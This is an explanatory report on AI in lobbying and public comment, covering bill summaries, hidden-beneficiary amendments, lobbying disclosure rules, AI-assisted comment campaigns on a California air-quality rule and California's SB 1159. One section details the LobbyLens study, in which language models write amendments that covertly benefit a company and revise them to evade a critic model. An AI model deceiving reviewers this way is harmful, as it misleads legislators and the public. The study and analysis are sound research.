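Of the tasks in Nay's experiment, lobbyists have adopted AI more for reading bills than for making judgments about them. In the FiscalNote survey, published in January 2026, 54% of respondents used AI to analyze and summarize bills, up from 30% a year earlier. A third used it to understand the impact of new legislation, up from 18%. The most common use in these results was brainstorming, at 57%.

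FiscalNote sells AI software for tracking legislation, so it has an interest in reporting rapid growth. The year-on-year changes are also unreliable, because the two surveys seem to have reached rather different groups. The share of respondents who said they worked mainly on state government rose from 24% to 63% between them, and FiscalNote's *State of Government Affairs 2025* (2025) drew on nearly 1,000 people, over five times as many as the later edition. The surveys are better evidence that AI summaries of bills are now common in the profession than that their use almost doubled in a year.

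At the same time, employers have become more careful. The share of respondents whose organizations were "very open" to AI fell from 57% to 41%, while the share in open but cautious organizations rose from 25% to 46%. Respondents worried about accuracy, vague answers and losing the habit of thinking critically.

McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that lobbyists and state lawmakers also use AI to transcribe legislative hearings posted on YouTube, which helps them track hundreds of bills across committees and states. A small organization that can't send someone to every hearing can now at least search the transcripts.

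Lobbyists mostly expect to keep the rest of the job. In the early days of ChatGPT, one told Bloomberg Government, for *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, that no tool could match a person who sizes up an audience within half a minute and gets a message across. In March 2026, *AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026) reported a similar view among Canadian lobbyists, who said that AI saves time but cannot replace strategy or relationships. Lobbyists have an obvious interest in believing this, but their clients' spending also supports it.

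Canada's lobbying commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, told Cnockaert that the existing code of conduct applies to lobbyists who use AI. They must act in good faith and take reasonable steps not to mislead anyone with the data they share. Under such a rule, blaming the model is not enough to excuse a lobbyist who passes on a statistic it invented.

### Whether cheaper lobbying helps nonprofits and citizens

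Nay hoped that AI would make lobbying work "differentially more affordable" to nonprofits and citizens, and so "democratize" some aspects of influence. The reasoning is that a large company already pays people to read every relevant bill, so AI would save it money but provide little new information. A tenants' group with one employee may go from reviewing almost no relevant bills to reviewing all of them.

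Some researchers are building tools for this purpose. *AI-Voyager* (2026) presents a public-interest system for questioning and contesting the rules that govern AI. Its instructions for reviewing answers require any claim that a bill lacks a safeguard to rest on enough of the text to establish this, because a safeguard missing from one section may appear in another. An untrained reader could easily miss an error of this kind.

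But companies can use cheap tools too, and can often get more out of them. Nay expected the models to do much better with more data about a company, and a large firm can supply its own sales figures, contracts and forecasts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Future of Government Relations in an AI-Driven World* (2026) describes chambers of commerce and trade associations already using AI for research, outreach and planning.

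Nay notes that some lawmakers already receive more mail from constituents than they can handle, and that AI could make this worse. Competent letters will no longer stand out if every group can send one on every bill. Offices may then give more attention to people they already know, which would favor established lobbyists.

In a field experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent state legislators thousands of advocacy emails, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only slightly less often. This suggests that a group without skilled writers can get some attention from legislators. But a reply doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and the experiment did not measure whether the emails changed any votes.

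Spending on lobbyists is a better guide to what organizations think works. Bloomberg Government found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for some of the biggest increases. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) put Anthropic's total since 2023 at just over $5.1 million. If producing text were the main obstacle in lobbying, the companies that make the best language models should need human lobbyists less than anyone, so their spending suggests that other obstacles matter more.

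These companies may be spending more because they have more at stake, and their lobbyists presumably use AI too. The behavior of newcomers is more telling. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists on AI issues for the first time as spending surged in early 2026. They hired people even though they could have used cheap models to read the bills and write the letters.

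Lobbyists' clients pay partly for access, which a nonprofit would still need even if its briefing paper were as good as theirs. On December 10, 2025, the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman joined technology executives at a televised White House meeting with President Trump and the commerce secretary. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that the visitors successfully pressed for measures to keep the United States ahead in AI, including more exports of AI chips.

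*Generative Influence*, a study by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that corporations and their trade groups made up 91 of the top 100 organizations lobbying on AI in 2025, including all of the top 30. After three years of cheap AI writing, nonprofits were still far from matching business in lobbying on this issue, though the figures don't prove that business gets its way.

The fight over tips shows the limits of better drafting. A language model could have helped the Independent Restaurant Coalition write an amendment to cover service charges, but the coalition had already objected publicly, and Congress still passed the law without the change.

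Nay's hope is more plausible where legislators have little help. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, told McQue that legislators in Vermont and many other states have no offices or paid staff. A clear summary or a workable draft from a citizens' group helps such a legislator more than it helps a senator with a team of lawyers. So does a draft from a company, and Nay warns that AI lobbying at state and local level could have more effect than in Washington while attracting less notice. Priestley said that policy staff worry about lobbyists using AI to write amendments that a committee then adopts without any lawyer reviewing them, though she did not know of a case of this.

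## Amendments that hide a benefit to one company, and lobbying disclosure

If a committee adopts amendments without reading them closely, a lobbyist can gain a lot from wording that looks harmless. The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes an unexpected one. Suppose a tax bill gives a credit to factories opened after June 1. An amendment that moves the date to May 1 looks like a minor correction, but it could be worth millions to the one company that opened a factory between those dates.

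In *Buying Amendments?* (2019) and a later book, McKay studied the bill that became the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. She compared the written requests of 866 lobbying groups with 564 amendments that senators offered in committee. She also used plagiarism-detection software to look for written evidence of favors, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*. Innocuous-looking phrases were more likely to come with special-interest money, though most of them never reached the bill.

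McKay reports in *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators* that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for members of the committee were four times more likely than others to have their requests introduced as amendments. Lobbyists may prefer to raise funds for senators who already agree with them, so this doesn't prove that the money bought the amendments.

### Why AI could make such amendments cheaper

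The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023) that AI would make microlegislation much easier to produce. Language models could draft many small changes to a bill and estimate whether a human reader would notice the significance of each one. An economic model could then estimate what each change was worth to the client. A third system, trained on past votes and donations, could suggest which legislators to approach. Well-paid lobbyists might need days or weeks to write and analyze a few such amendments, while software could do this for any number of bills almost at once.

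Sanders and Schneier described the full system as hypothetical, and thought the economic step was the hardest because it requires estimating the financial effect of legal wording. Later tax experiments by Blair-Stanek and colleagues support this view. The models they tested produced some workable tax strategies, but an expert had to pick them out. Generating a million possible amendments would help a lobbyist little without a reliable way to rank them.

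People would also still have to supply access and campaign money, so Sanders and Schneier expected AI to amplify the advantages of people who already have influence. They were most concerned about state and local legislatures, where elections are cheap and, with AI, a company could afford to lobby in many places at once. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), they cite research showing that state legislatures with few resources borrow the most text from other states and from lobbyists.

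A law with a hidden beneficiary isn't always bad. Sanders and Schneier give the example of a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms, but parents who cared about privacy also had good reasons to support it. A review of McKay's book by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, adds that lobbying is adversarial and gives officials useful information. Google, for example, had an incentive to tell legislators what Microsoft was doing. Rival lobbyists offer less protection when the cost of an amendment is spread across millions of taxpayers who each lose a few cents, because none of them would hire a lobbyist to object.

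### The LobbyLens study

*Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, including Nay, 2024) tested whether language models could write amendments of this kind. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*. The researchers built a dataset, LobbyLens, that matches 936 bills in Congress with public companies in related businesses. Each bill is paired with 4 to 12 companies, making 4,439 pairs, about nine times as many as Nay had used.

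In each trial, one model played a lobbyist for one of the companies. It received a summary of the bill and a description of the company's business, and drafted an amendment that would help the company while appearing to serve some other purpose. A second model, the critic, tried to identify the beneficiary. It compared the companies on the bill's list two at a time, choosing the one that would gain more, and the researchers combined these choices into a ranking. If the true beneficiary came first, the critic explained its reasoning and the lobbyist model revised the amendment, up to twice.

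The researchers used six models from the Qwen, Mistral and Yi families. In the table, "7B" means that a model has seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size.

| Lobbyist | Critic | Beneficiary named, first draft | Beneficiary named, after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 43% | 23% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 7B | 45% | 31% |
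| Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B | 61% | 36% |
| Qwen 72B | Qwen 72B | 84% | 41% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | 75% | 48% |

Random guessing would have named the beneficiary of about 21% of first drafts, because it would be right on average once per bill, or 936 times in 4,439 trials. Even the weakest critics did about twice as well on first drafts. Larger critics were better at naming the beneficiary of a first draft, but larger lobbyists improved more when they revised. The last two rows suggest that a reviewer with a much stronger model than the lobbyist has an advantage, though a smaller one against the 14B model.

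An amendment can also escape notice because it no longer helps anyone, so the researchers had the largest Qwen model judge whether each amendment would still produce the intended benefit. Among the amendments that model had written itself, it judged that 96% of first drafts would do so, and 84% after the revisions, a much smaller drop than in the critic's success rate. Ten human evaluators reviewed a sample of 100 trials and found the intended benefit in 90% of first drafts and 81% of second drafts, close to the model's figures. They considered 83% of the planned benefits substantial. Where two evaluators saw the same material, they agreed about three-quarters of the time.

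The human check did not test whether people could identify the beneficiary, so the study measured only how well language models mislead other language models. Dogra and colleagues list deception of humans as a question for future work.

The scoring may also exaggerate how well the revisions worked. A trial ended and counted as a successful deception as soon as the critic named the wrong company, so the critic's success rate could only fall from round to round, even if a revision was no better disguised than the previous draft. Every company on the list was also in a business related to the bill, so a revised amendment might have helped a rival more than the client. The critic would then name the "wrong" company, although the amendment was closer to ordinary industry lobbying than to microlegislation.

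People had asked the model to hide the benefit, as with Nay's second letter. In a smaller run with Qwen 14B, the critic named the beneficiary for 62% of first drafts when the instructions included hiding the benefit, and for 78% when they did not.

### Artificial critics and real legislative review

In some ways, a legislator's staff have a harder job than the critic. Nobody gives them a list of companies that is certain to include the beneficiary, or tells them that there is a hidden benefit to find. They may also have to read a bill of several thousand pages shortly before a vote, whereas LobbyLens excluded long bills. Open-ended searching seems to be much harder for models. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested whether six models from the first half of 2025 could find flaws that lawyers had planted in existing legislation, and the best model found only 10% of them.

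Staff also have information the critic lacked. They know which member offered the amendment, can ask who requested it, and may hear from a competitor who has spotted the problem. McKay found her evidence by comparing amendments with lobbyists' requests, donations and fundraising events, and a reviewer who had only the amendments would have missed most of it.

Dogra and colleagues also point out that some of the states whose bills showed the largest drops in detection have less professional legislatures, meaning members have less time, pay and support. This is weak evidence about those legislatures, because all of the bills were in Congress and the critic reading them was a language model. A useful follow-up would be to give real legislative staff amendments with and without hidden beneficiaries, under normal deadlines, and measure how many they catch with and without AI help.

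### Who counts as a lobbyist

If an amendment's wording doesn't show who benefits, the public needs to know who lobbied for it. In the United States, whether the public can find out depends largely on whether that person had to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The U.S. Code defines a lobbyist as an "individual" whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact. A lobbying contact is a communication with a legislator, a legislator's staff or a senior official to influence policy. The definition excludes anyone who spends less than 20% of their time for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period.

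Lobbying activities include contacts and the research and preparation for them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which is not legally binding, adds that monitoring an issue generally counts if the person is contemplating future contacts. Research, preparation and monitoring are the tasks that lobbyists most readily hand to AI.

A consultant who works 100 hours for a client in three months might spend five hours meeting legislators and 20 on research and drafting for those meetings. Lobbying then takes up 25% of the time, so the consultant is a lobbyist under the Act. If software then saves 10 hours of the research and drafting, lobbying takes 15 hours out of 90, or 16.7%, and the consultant is no longer a lobbyist, despite holding the same meetings and asking for the same things. Because the other work still takes 75 hours, saving more than 6.25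 hours would be enough to bring lobbying below the 20% threshold.

AI doesn't always have this effect. If it also cut the consultant's other work from 75 hours to 45, lobbying would take 15 hours out of 60, or 25% again. If the consultant spent the 10 saved hours on more lobbying meetings, the share would not change. Software that sped up only the other work would raise the share and could force someone to register for the first time. Full-time lobbyists are far above 20% and would be unaffected. People who lobby as a sideline, such as consultants, trade association staff and company lawyers, are the most likely to drop out of the register.

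Company lawyers may be the most important of these. Nay's model wrote its letters in the name of a drug company's general counsel. A general counsel who took five minutes to review and sign each of 50 such letters would spend about four hours on them, less than 1% of a normal three months' work. The Act does not limit how many contacts a person may make while staying under 20%. It is unclear whether any individual would have made the contacts if the company let an AI agent send the letters by itself.

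In an example in the House guidance, dividing the work has the same result without AI. Two lawyers at a firm work for a client. One spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, including some contacts with officials, and the other spends 25% but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays it for lobbying. Software that does the preparation can replace the second lawyer and further reduce the hours the first has to count.

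An organization whose own staff lobby for it is also exempt if its lobbying expenses stay at or below $16,000 in a quarter. For a lobbying firm, the limit is $3,500 in income from a given client. These are the 2025 figures; the base amounts in the statute, $10,000 and $2,500, rise with inflation every four years. In another of the guidance's examples, a trade association spends $8,500 on its lobbyist's work and $8,500 on a second employee who supports him. The total is $17,000, so the association has to register. If a $500 software subscription replaced the second employee's work, the association would be exempt. Its total would be $9,000 even if the subscription counted as a lobbying expense, as payments to outside contractors do.

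Nobody seems well placed to say how often this happens. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checks lobbyists' reports every year. But GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) says the law doesn't require the agency to look for organizations that should have registered but didn't. An organization that stopped registering because software had saved its staff a few hours wouldn't be breaking the law anyway.

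### Proposals for stronger disclosure

Registration alone would not expose much microlegislation. Lobbyists' quarterly reports list the client, the lobbyists, the general issues, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the money involved, but they don't have to include the wording a lobbyist asked for.

Sanders and Schneier want stronger disclosure rules for all lobbyists, "whether they're entirely human or AI-assisted". Such rules could require lobbyists to publish, within a few days of a meeting, a short summary of what they requested and why they think it is in the general interest. Sanders and Schneier also want Congress to rely less on enormous bills that it must pass by a deadline, and to leave more time between an amendment and the vote. The main strength of these proposals is that they apply whether or not AI wrote the amendment. Someone tracing a suspicious change in a tax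 bill would learn more from the lobbyist's request than from the name of the software used to write it.

In January 2026, Representative Delia Ramirez and three colleagues introduced the *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act* (2026), which would lower the limit from 20% to 10% of a person's time. The consultant at 16.7% would then have to register, and software would have to save almost 17 of the 25 lobbying hours for the consultant to avoid registering. The bill would also treat some paid advisers as having made a lobbying contact that was made by someone else. This would apply if they had the authority to direct or substantially influence the contact, gave paid advice in support of it, and knew that it took place. The bill does not mention AI, and its new rule for advisers applies only to individuals, so it would still not cover software that did the same work.

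A rule that lobbyists must disclose their use of AI would go further than either proposal. The best argument for it is that legislators could allow for the chance that a letter had little human review. They could also see whether many similar requests reflected wide concern or a single automated campaign.

One objection to making lobbyists report whether they used AI is that most would soon answer yes. More than half of the respondents to FiscalNote's 2026 survey already used it to analyze and summarize bills. A yes-or-no answer also wouldn't distinguish using AI to correct spelling from using it to write a letter that nobody read before it was sent. A detailed log of every use would be more informative, but it would be a considerable burden for the 13,699 people who lobbied the federal government in 2025, according to OpenSecrets data cited by Public Citizen. There is room to ask for a little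 more in the current reports, which 85 of the 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's question said were very or somewhat easy to complete. Adding a sentence on what the lobbyist requested would probably be more useful than adding a question about AI.

Enforcement would be harder. Sanders and Schneier expect methods for detecting AI-written text to lag behind the models, and think nobody will be able to tell from the text alone that a person and an AI wrote it together. An investigator would need the lobbyist's own records, but the Act does not require lobbyists to keep records supporting their reports.

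The federal prosecutors who enforce the Act already have a large caseload. As of February 2026, they had one full-time coordinator for this work and three part-time paralegals, with attorneys helping as needed. They received 12,391 referrals about missing reports for the filing years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46% of these cases. The prosecutors told GAO that their resources were adequate and that many of the unresolved cases concerned people who no longer lobbied for the firm involved. But a false statement that a person wrote a letter unaided is harder to notice than a missing report.

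The First Amendment to the US Constitution also protects the right to petition the government. *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, recounts that President Clinton raised the conflict between this right and the control of special interests when he signed the Act in 1995. A duty to disclose the use of AI would not stop anyone from petitioning, but it could discourage people who find the rules confusing or fear that officials will ignore letters marked as AI-assisted. Many of them would be the citizens and small nonprofits that Nay hoped AI would help. If the duty applied only to registered lobbyists, the spending limits would protect most small groups, but the duty would also miss the company lawyer with 50 letters.

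The Act exempts several of the most public ways of petitioning. Testimony to a congressional committee and written comments on a proposed regulation are not lobbying contacts, so a company that only files comments does not have to register, even if it uses a language model to write thousands of them.

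## AI-written public comments on a California air-quality rule

In the months before June 2025, an air-quality regulator in Southern California received more than 20,000 emails opposing two of its proposed rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. A company that advertises AI-powered campaign tools had organized the emails, and some of the named senders later said they knew nothing about them. Many California officials now cite the case as proof that AI-written comments can defeat a regulation. It is still uncertain how much of the text AI wrote and whether the emails defeated the rules.

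### The rules, the campaign and the vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Los Angeles and neighboring counties. Its proposed rules 1111 and 1121 would have gradually reduced sales of gas furnaces and gas water heaters without banning them. These appliances emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the targets were for electric heat pumps to reach 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives. The local gas utility, SoCalGas, opposed the rules, as did several realtors' associations and chambers of commerce. Many residents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes.

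Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, ran the email campaign. The firm's clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. Klink did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid for the campaign, so nobody has publicly established whether Sempra did.

Klink hired CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that called itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". In Product Hunt's *CiviClick AI*, the company describes its product as software for building web pages where "real constituents" can send personalized messages to officials. CiviClick also offers an AI feature that writes an email from a user's answers to questions about how an issue affects them, such as what a tax increase would do to their budget.

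Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described the campaign in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said the goal was "real emails from real voters". Clevinger said the company had approached more than half a million people and generated over 20,000 messages. That is about one message for every 25 people, so the total alone does not suggest forgery. The district amended the rules midway through the campaign, and its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick ran a second round, which Klink said produced three times as many emails as the first.

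On June 6, 2025, about 250 people joined the board's meeting in person or online to speak for or against the rules. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee. Clevinger said "we won by one vote", and Klink believed CiviClick's work had made "the ultimate difference".

The campaign attracted little attention outside the industry until the Los Angeles Times obtained the district's records and published its findings in February 2026. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* is a reprint of the newspaper's article. The headline states as fact that AI generated the comments and that they affected the vote, but the article qualifies both claims.

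### What is known about the emails

The district's staff had become suspicious before the article appeared. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several emails came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Software that sends messages for its users could produce the same pattern, so the shared address doesn't prove that anyone forged the emails.

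The staff then contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they had no knowledge of it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, made separate inquiries. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, reports that all four people he reached denied writing a message.

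The staff check shows that some names probably appeared without permission, but it gives almost no indication of how many. The share of false emails in the sample could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 people who didn't reply had written theirs, to almost 99%, if none of them had. People who discover that a stranger has used their name may also be more likely to reply than people who remember writing, and a few people may have forgotten filling in a form. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion, but advocates of the rules have been less cautious. Three people denied sending the comments, which Mary Nichols, a former head of California's state air regulator, accurately described as "a majority of respondents".

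The evidence that AI wrote the emails is mostly indirect. CiviClick advertises AI tools, and Clevinger said in the interview that the campaign had used personalized messages instead of the usual form letters. The Los Angeles Times said from the start that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since told the newspaper and Takemura that CiviClick did not use its AI tools in this campaign, and the company denies sending any email without consent. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club is "highly skeptical" of the denial and wants an official investigation. CiviClick's internal records could probably settle the matter, but obtaining them would take an investigator with legal powers.

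Unnamed insiders at the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The district's spokeswoman would not comment, and neither the newspaper nor Takemura quotes a board member who changed sides because of the emails. The board was also under a lot of other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. In the weeks before the vote, a federal prosecutor appointed by President Trump had warned that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), a post on the UCLA law blog Legal Planet by a writer who followed the hearing, notes that the speakers were divided and all seemed to be real people.

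The margin was two votes, and one member changing sides would have produced a tie, so a modest influence could have been enough to decide the outcome. But the people most certain that the emails were decisive all have reasons to say so. Klink and CiviClick sell campaigns, and environmental groups want the district to reconsider the rules.

### Forged letters in the Bay Area and planning objections in Britain

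Another campaign, aimed at the air regulator for the San Francisco Bay Area, produced better evidence of forgery from far fewer emails. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors the fossil fuel and utility industries, used a public records request to obtain 85 emails sent to the regulator's board members through a platform called Speak4. According to Sierra Club (2026), the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of the emails, or about 12%, were sent in people's names without their consent. One man said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." Nobody can calculate a similar minimum for South Coast.

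The group behind the campaign was the Common Sense Coalition, a project of a local business association whose members include Chevron and other oil companies. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but the coalition says its campaign used none. A newspaper syndicate had to correct Nichols's column, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments*, because it had originally stated the use of AI as fact. Green (October 2026) reported Chevron's contribution in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, and said that the group had claimed victory after officials recommended delaying the rules.

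Similar complaints have come from North Carolina. Two county commissioners there replied to emails, also sent through CiviClick, that supported a gas pipeline, and found that the constituents named on them hadn't written them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several places receiving seemingly fake messages against renewable energy.

People can forge public comments without a language model. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers, and investigators later found that about 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted millions of them. New York's attorney general fined companies that had impersonated millions of real people. Officials can spot a million copies of the same paragraph in seconds. A language model can make forgeries harder to detect by wording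 each message differently and giving each supposed sender a plausible story.

The British service Objector uses AI openly, and its customers are real people. Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan to convert a building near their home into a mosque. A resident gives Objector a planning application, and it looks for grounds for objection and ranks each as high, medium or low impact. It then drafts an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee, and can generate a video to influence councillors. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that experts feared such services could bring the planning system to a halt.

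Comparing the Bay Area letters with Objector helps separate the different problems that the phrase "AI-generated comments" covers. The Bay Area letters involved false identity. Ten people were put on record with opinions they had not expressed, which would be just as wrong if a human had written every word. A board could also easily read the 85 known emails.

The person named on an Objector letter really does object, and the software helps with the writing. People had this kind of help before AI. For the South Coast rules, *SCAQMD Sample Opposition Letter*, posted on a website for a state Assembly district, gave opponents a ready-made letter to email to the air district, with highlighted spaces for their name and a short description. An AI service may well give a resident a better letter, since it can respond to the details of the case. It may be most useful to people who write poorly, have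 a disability or cannot afford a planning consultant.

The problem with Objector is the volume of objections it could produce. If writing an objection takes five minutes instead of several evenings, more people will object, and each objection may be longer and cite more policies. Planning officers must read them all, including any that rest on a policy the model has misunderstood. Residents can therefore delay a decision for everyone even though none of them has done anything wrong individually. South Coast definitely had a problem with the volume of comments and probably had some comments submitted under false identities, but how much of each is unknown.

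### Whether officials weigh arguments or count heads

The effect of a large number of comments depends on what officials do with them. In federal notice and comment, officials are meant to weigh arguments. If 300 people had asked the Treasury to apply the cap on tips to each spouse, it would have given the same reply as it would to one person, because the statute did not allow it.

For officials who work like this, the ten-thousandth email saying that heat pumps are expensive adds nothing to the first. The main harm of a flood of such emails is that staff spend time reading them and may overlook the one comment with a new argument. AI can help with both problems. Schneier on Security's *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* suggests that it could pick out what is distinctive in a person's comment instead of obscuring it.

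If officials count comments for and against a rule, every forged email works like a forged vote. The South Coast board had reason to count, because its members include county supervisors and city council members, who want to know whether a decision will anger voters. One of the opposition emails filed by South Coast AQMD (2025) contains no argument beyond high costs, but it includes the warning "We will remember how you vote." That warning is relevant to an elected official only if a voter sent it.

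Even without forgeries, the count would have been a poor measure of public opinion. There was about one email for every 850 residents, and a campaign had chosen whom to ask. The count also didn't show whether people understood the proposal. Klink himself said one of the two rules was about air conditioners, but they covered furnaces and water heaters. The board would have learned much more from a survey of a thousand randomly chosen residents who were given a fair summary of the rules.

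Personal testimony doesn't fit neatly into either approach. Suppose a homeowner writes that an electrician quoted her $6,000 to upgrade her wiring for a heat pump. If she and the quote are real, this is evidence about the cost of the rule, and even an agency that ignores the number of comments should consider it. But language models make such stories very easy to invent, and an invented one could mislead careful officials who would never be swayed by a form letter.

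Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to label each commenter as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation plans to use AI to detect comments' "sentiment". These labels save time but leave out commenters' reasons. If officials start to rely on counts of supporters and opponents, forged comments will become more effective.

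### California's new law

State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on February 18, 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its report. California's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking give rights to any "person" or "member of the public". The bill would exclude AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from these terms. An agency could then disregard a comment or records request that came from a machine acting on its own.

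Cabaldon was mainly concerned about small local governments. In KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026), he asks how officials can find "three or four real human beings" in 48 hours among 30,000 automated comments. The Senate passed the bill 38–0 in May, with support from the Bay Area air regulator and dozens of cities, counties and their associations. In a joint letter, the local governments' associations claimed that a consultant had used AI to generate the South Coast emails and that "many" people had disowned them. Both claims went beyond the evidence, since CiviClick had denied the first and "many" referred to three people.

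Only two groups registered opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected that officials would decide which comments came from humans without clear criteria. Officials would probably have to investigate commenters to do this accurately, although people speaking at local meetings in California may use an alias and need not give an address. The First Amendment Coalition, an open-government advocacy group, feared that an agency could ignore a records request from someone inconvenient by declaring the requester to be an AI. It also pointed out that a reporter might reasonably use AI to send the same request to agencies across the state, and that agencies could already push back against overly broad requests.

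The committee agreed in part, noting that no California agency was treating AI systems as people, which made the bill's practical effect unclear. Cabaldon accepted amendments that changed the bill considerably. One protects people who use AI to take part, including as assistive technology for a disability, as long as the "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with ordinary human participation. Another makes it illegal to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted an agency or appeared before it. An existing California law against deceptive bots covered sales and elections, but not comments on regulations.

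The Assembly passed the amended bill 74–0 on August 13, and the Senate approved the changes 37–0 a week later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which reproduces the final text, notes that most California laws take effect on the January 1 after they are signed.

The definition of "person" would have made little difference to the South Coast case, because CiviClick's emails claimed to come from residents. If the residents had agreed to them, each was a human being sending perhaps one or two messages, which the new law protects even if AI wrote every word. The law limits volume per person, so 20,000 people could send one email each without exceeding it. Someone in California who used a service like Objector to fight a single development would also be protected, but might not be if they used it to object to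 every application in a county.

The ban on impersonation is more useful, but it applies only where somebody used AI. It would not cover the college student's millions of comments in 2017, or any forged emails in the CiviClick and Common Sense Coalition campaigns if those groups are telling the truth about their methods. Prosecutors would have to rely on older laws against fraud and identity theft in these cases. Advocates have already asked them to do so, and Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials joined the request. The new section also states no penalty of its own. A ban on submitting comments in other people's names without permission, by any method, would have been simpler and would have covered all of these cases.

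### Detecting AI or checking identity

SB 1159 allows agencies to use a "disclosure verification tool" to determine whether AI is present. Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, requires companies with large generative AI systems to offer these tools for free, so that people can check whether a company's own system made a piece of content. According to the committee's analysis, that law covers audio, images and video. It doesn't cover text, so the tools would not have helped with the South Coast emails. They might help an agency that suspects a video of a resident at an online hearing is fake.

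Agencies could buy software marketed as able to recognize AI-written text, and some are considering screening systems, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). The South Coast emails show why such detection is difficult. In the batch from May 2025, one message is two blunt sentences with a typing error, and another formally cites both rule numbers and the date of the public notice. A careful resident or someone using a sample letter could have written the formal one, though a reader might guess that a machine did. A model told to vary its style could just as easily have written the blunt one. Futurism found that CiviClick advertised "auto-randomizing" messages.

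Suppose that a perfect detector existed. It would still answer the wrong question, as four versions of an email from the same resident show.

| How the email came about | Did the resident agree to it? | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|
| She asks a chatbot to write it and sends it | Yes | AI |
| She signs a letter that a campaign's staff wrote | Yes | Human |
| A campaign has AI write it and uses her name without asking | No | AI |
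| A campaign worker types it and uses her name without asking | No | Human |

An agency that discarded every comment marked "AI" would throw out the resident's own email and keep a forged one that wasn't marked. This would most affect people who need help with writing, whom the amendments to SB 1159 were meant to protect.

Checking identity is more direct. An O'Reilly article points out that federal agencies don't have to verify who commenters are, and that in 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring confirmation that each electronic comment comes from a real person. South Coast was considering a secure portal for comments. Even asking each sender to click an emailed link would have caught some forgeries, though not those sent from an address the forger controlled. But people who fear an employer or a neighbor may stay silent if they have to prove who they are. An agency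 that weighs arguments could avoid this by reading anonymous comments and asking for verification only when a comment's value depends on who sent it, as with the homeowner's $6,000 quote.

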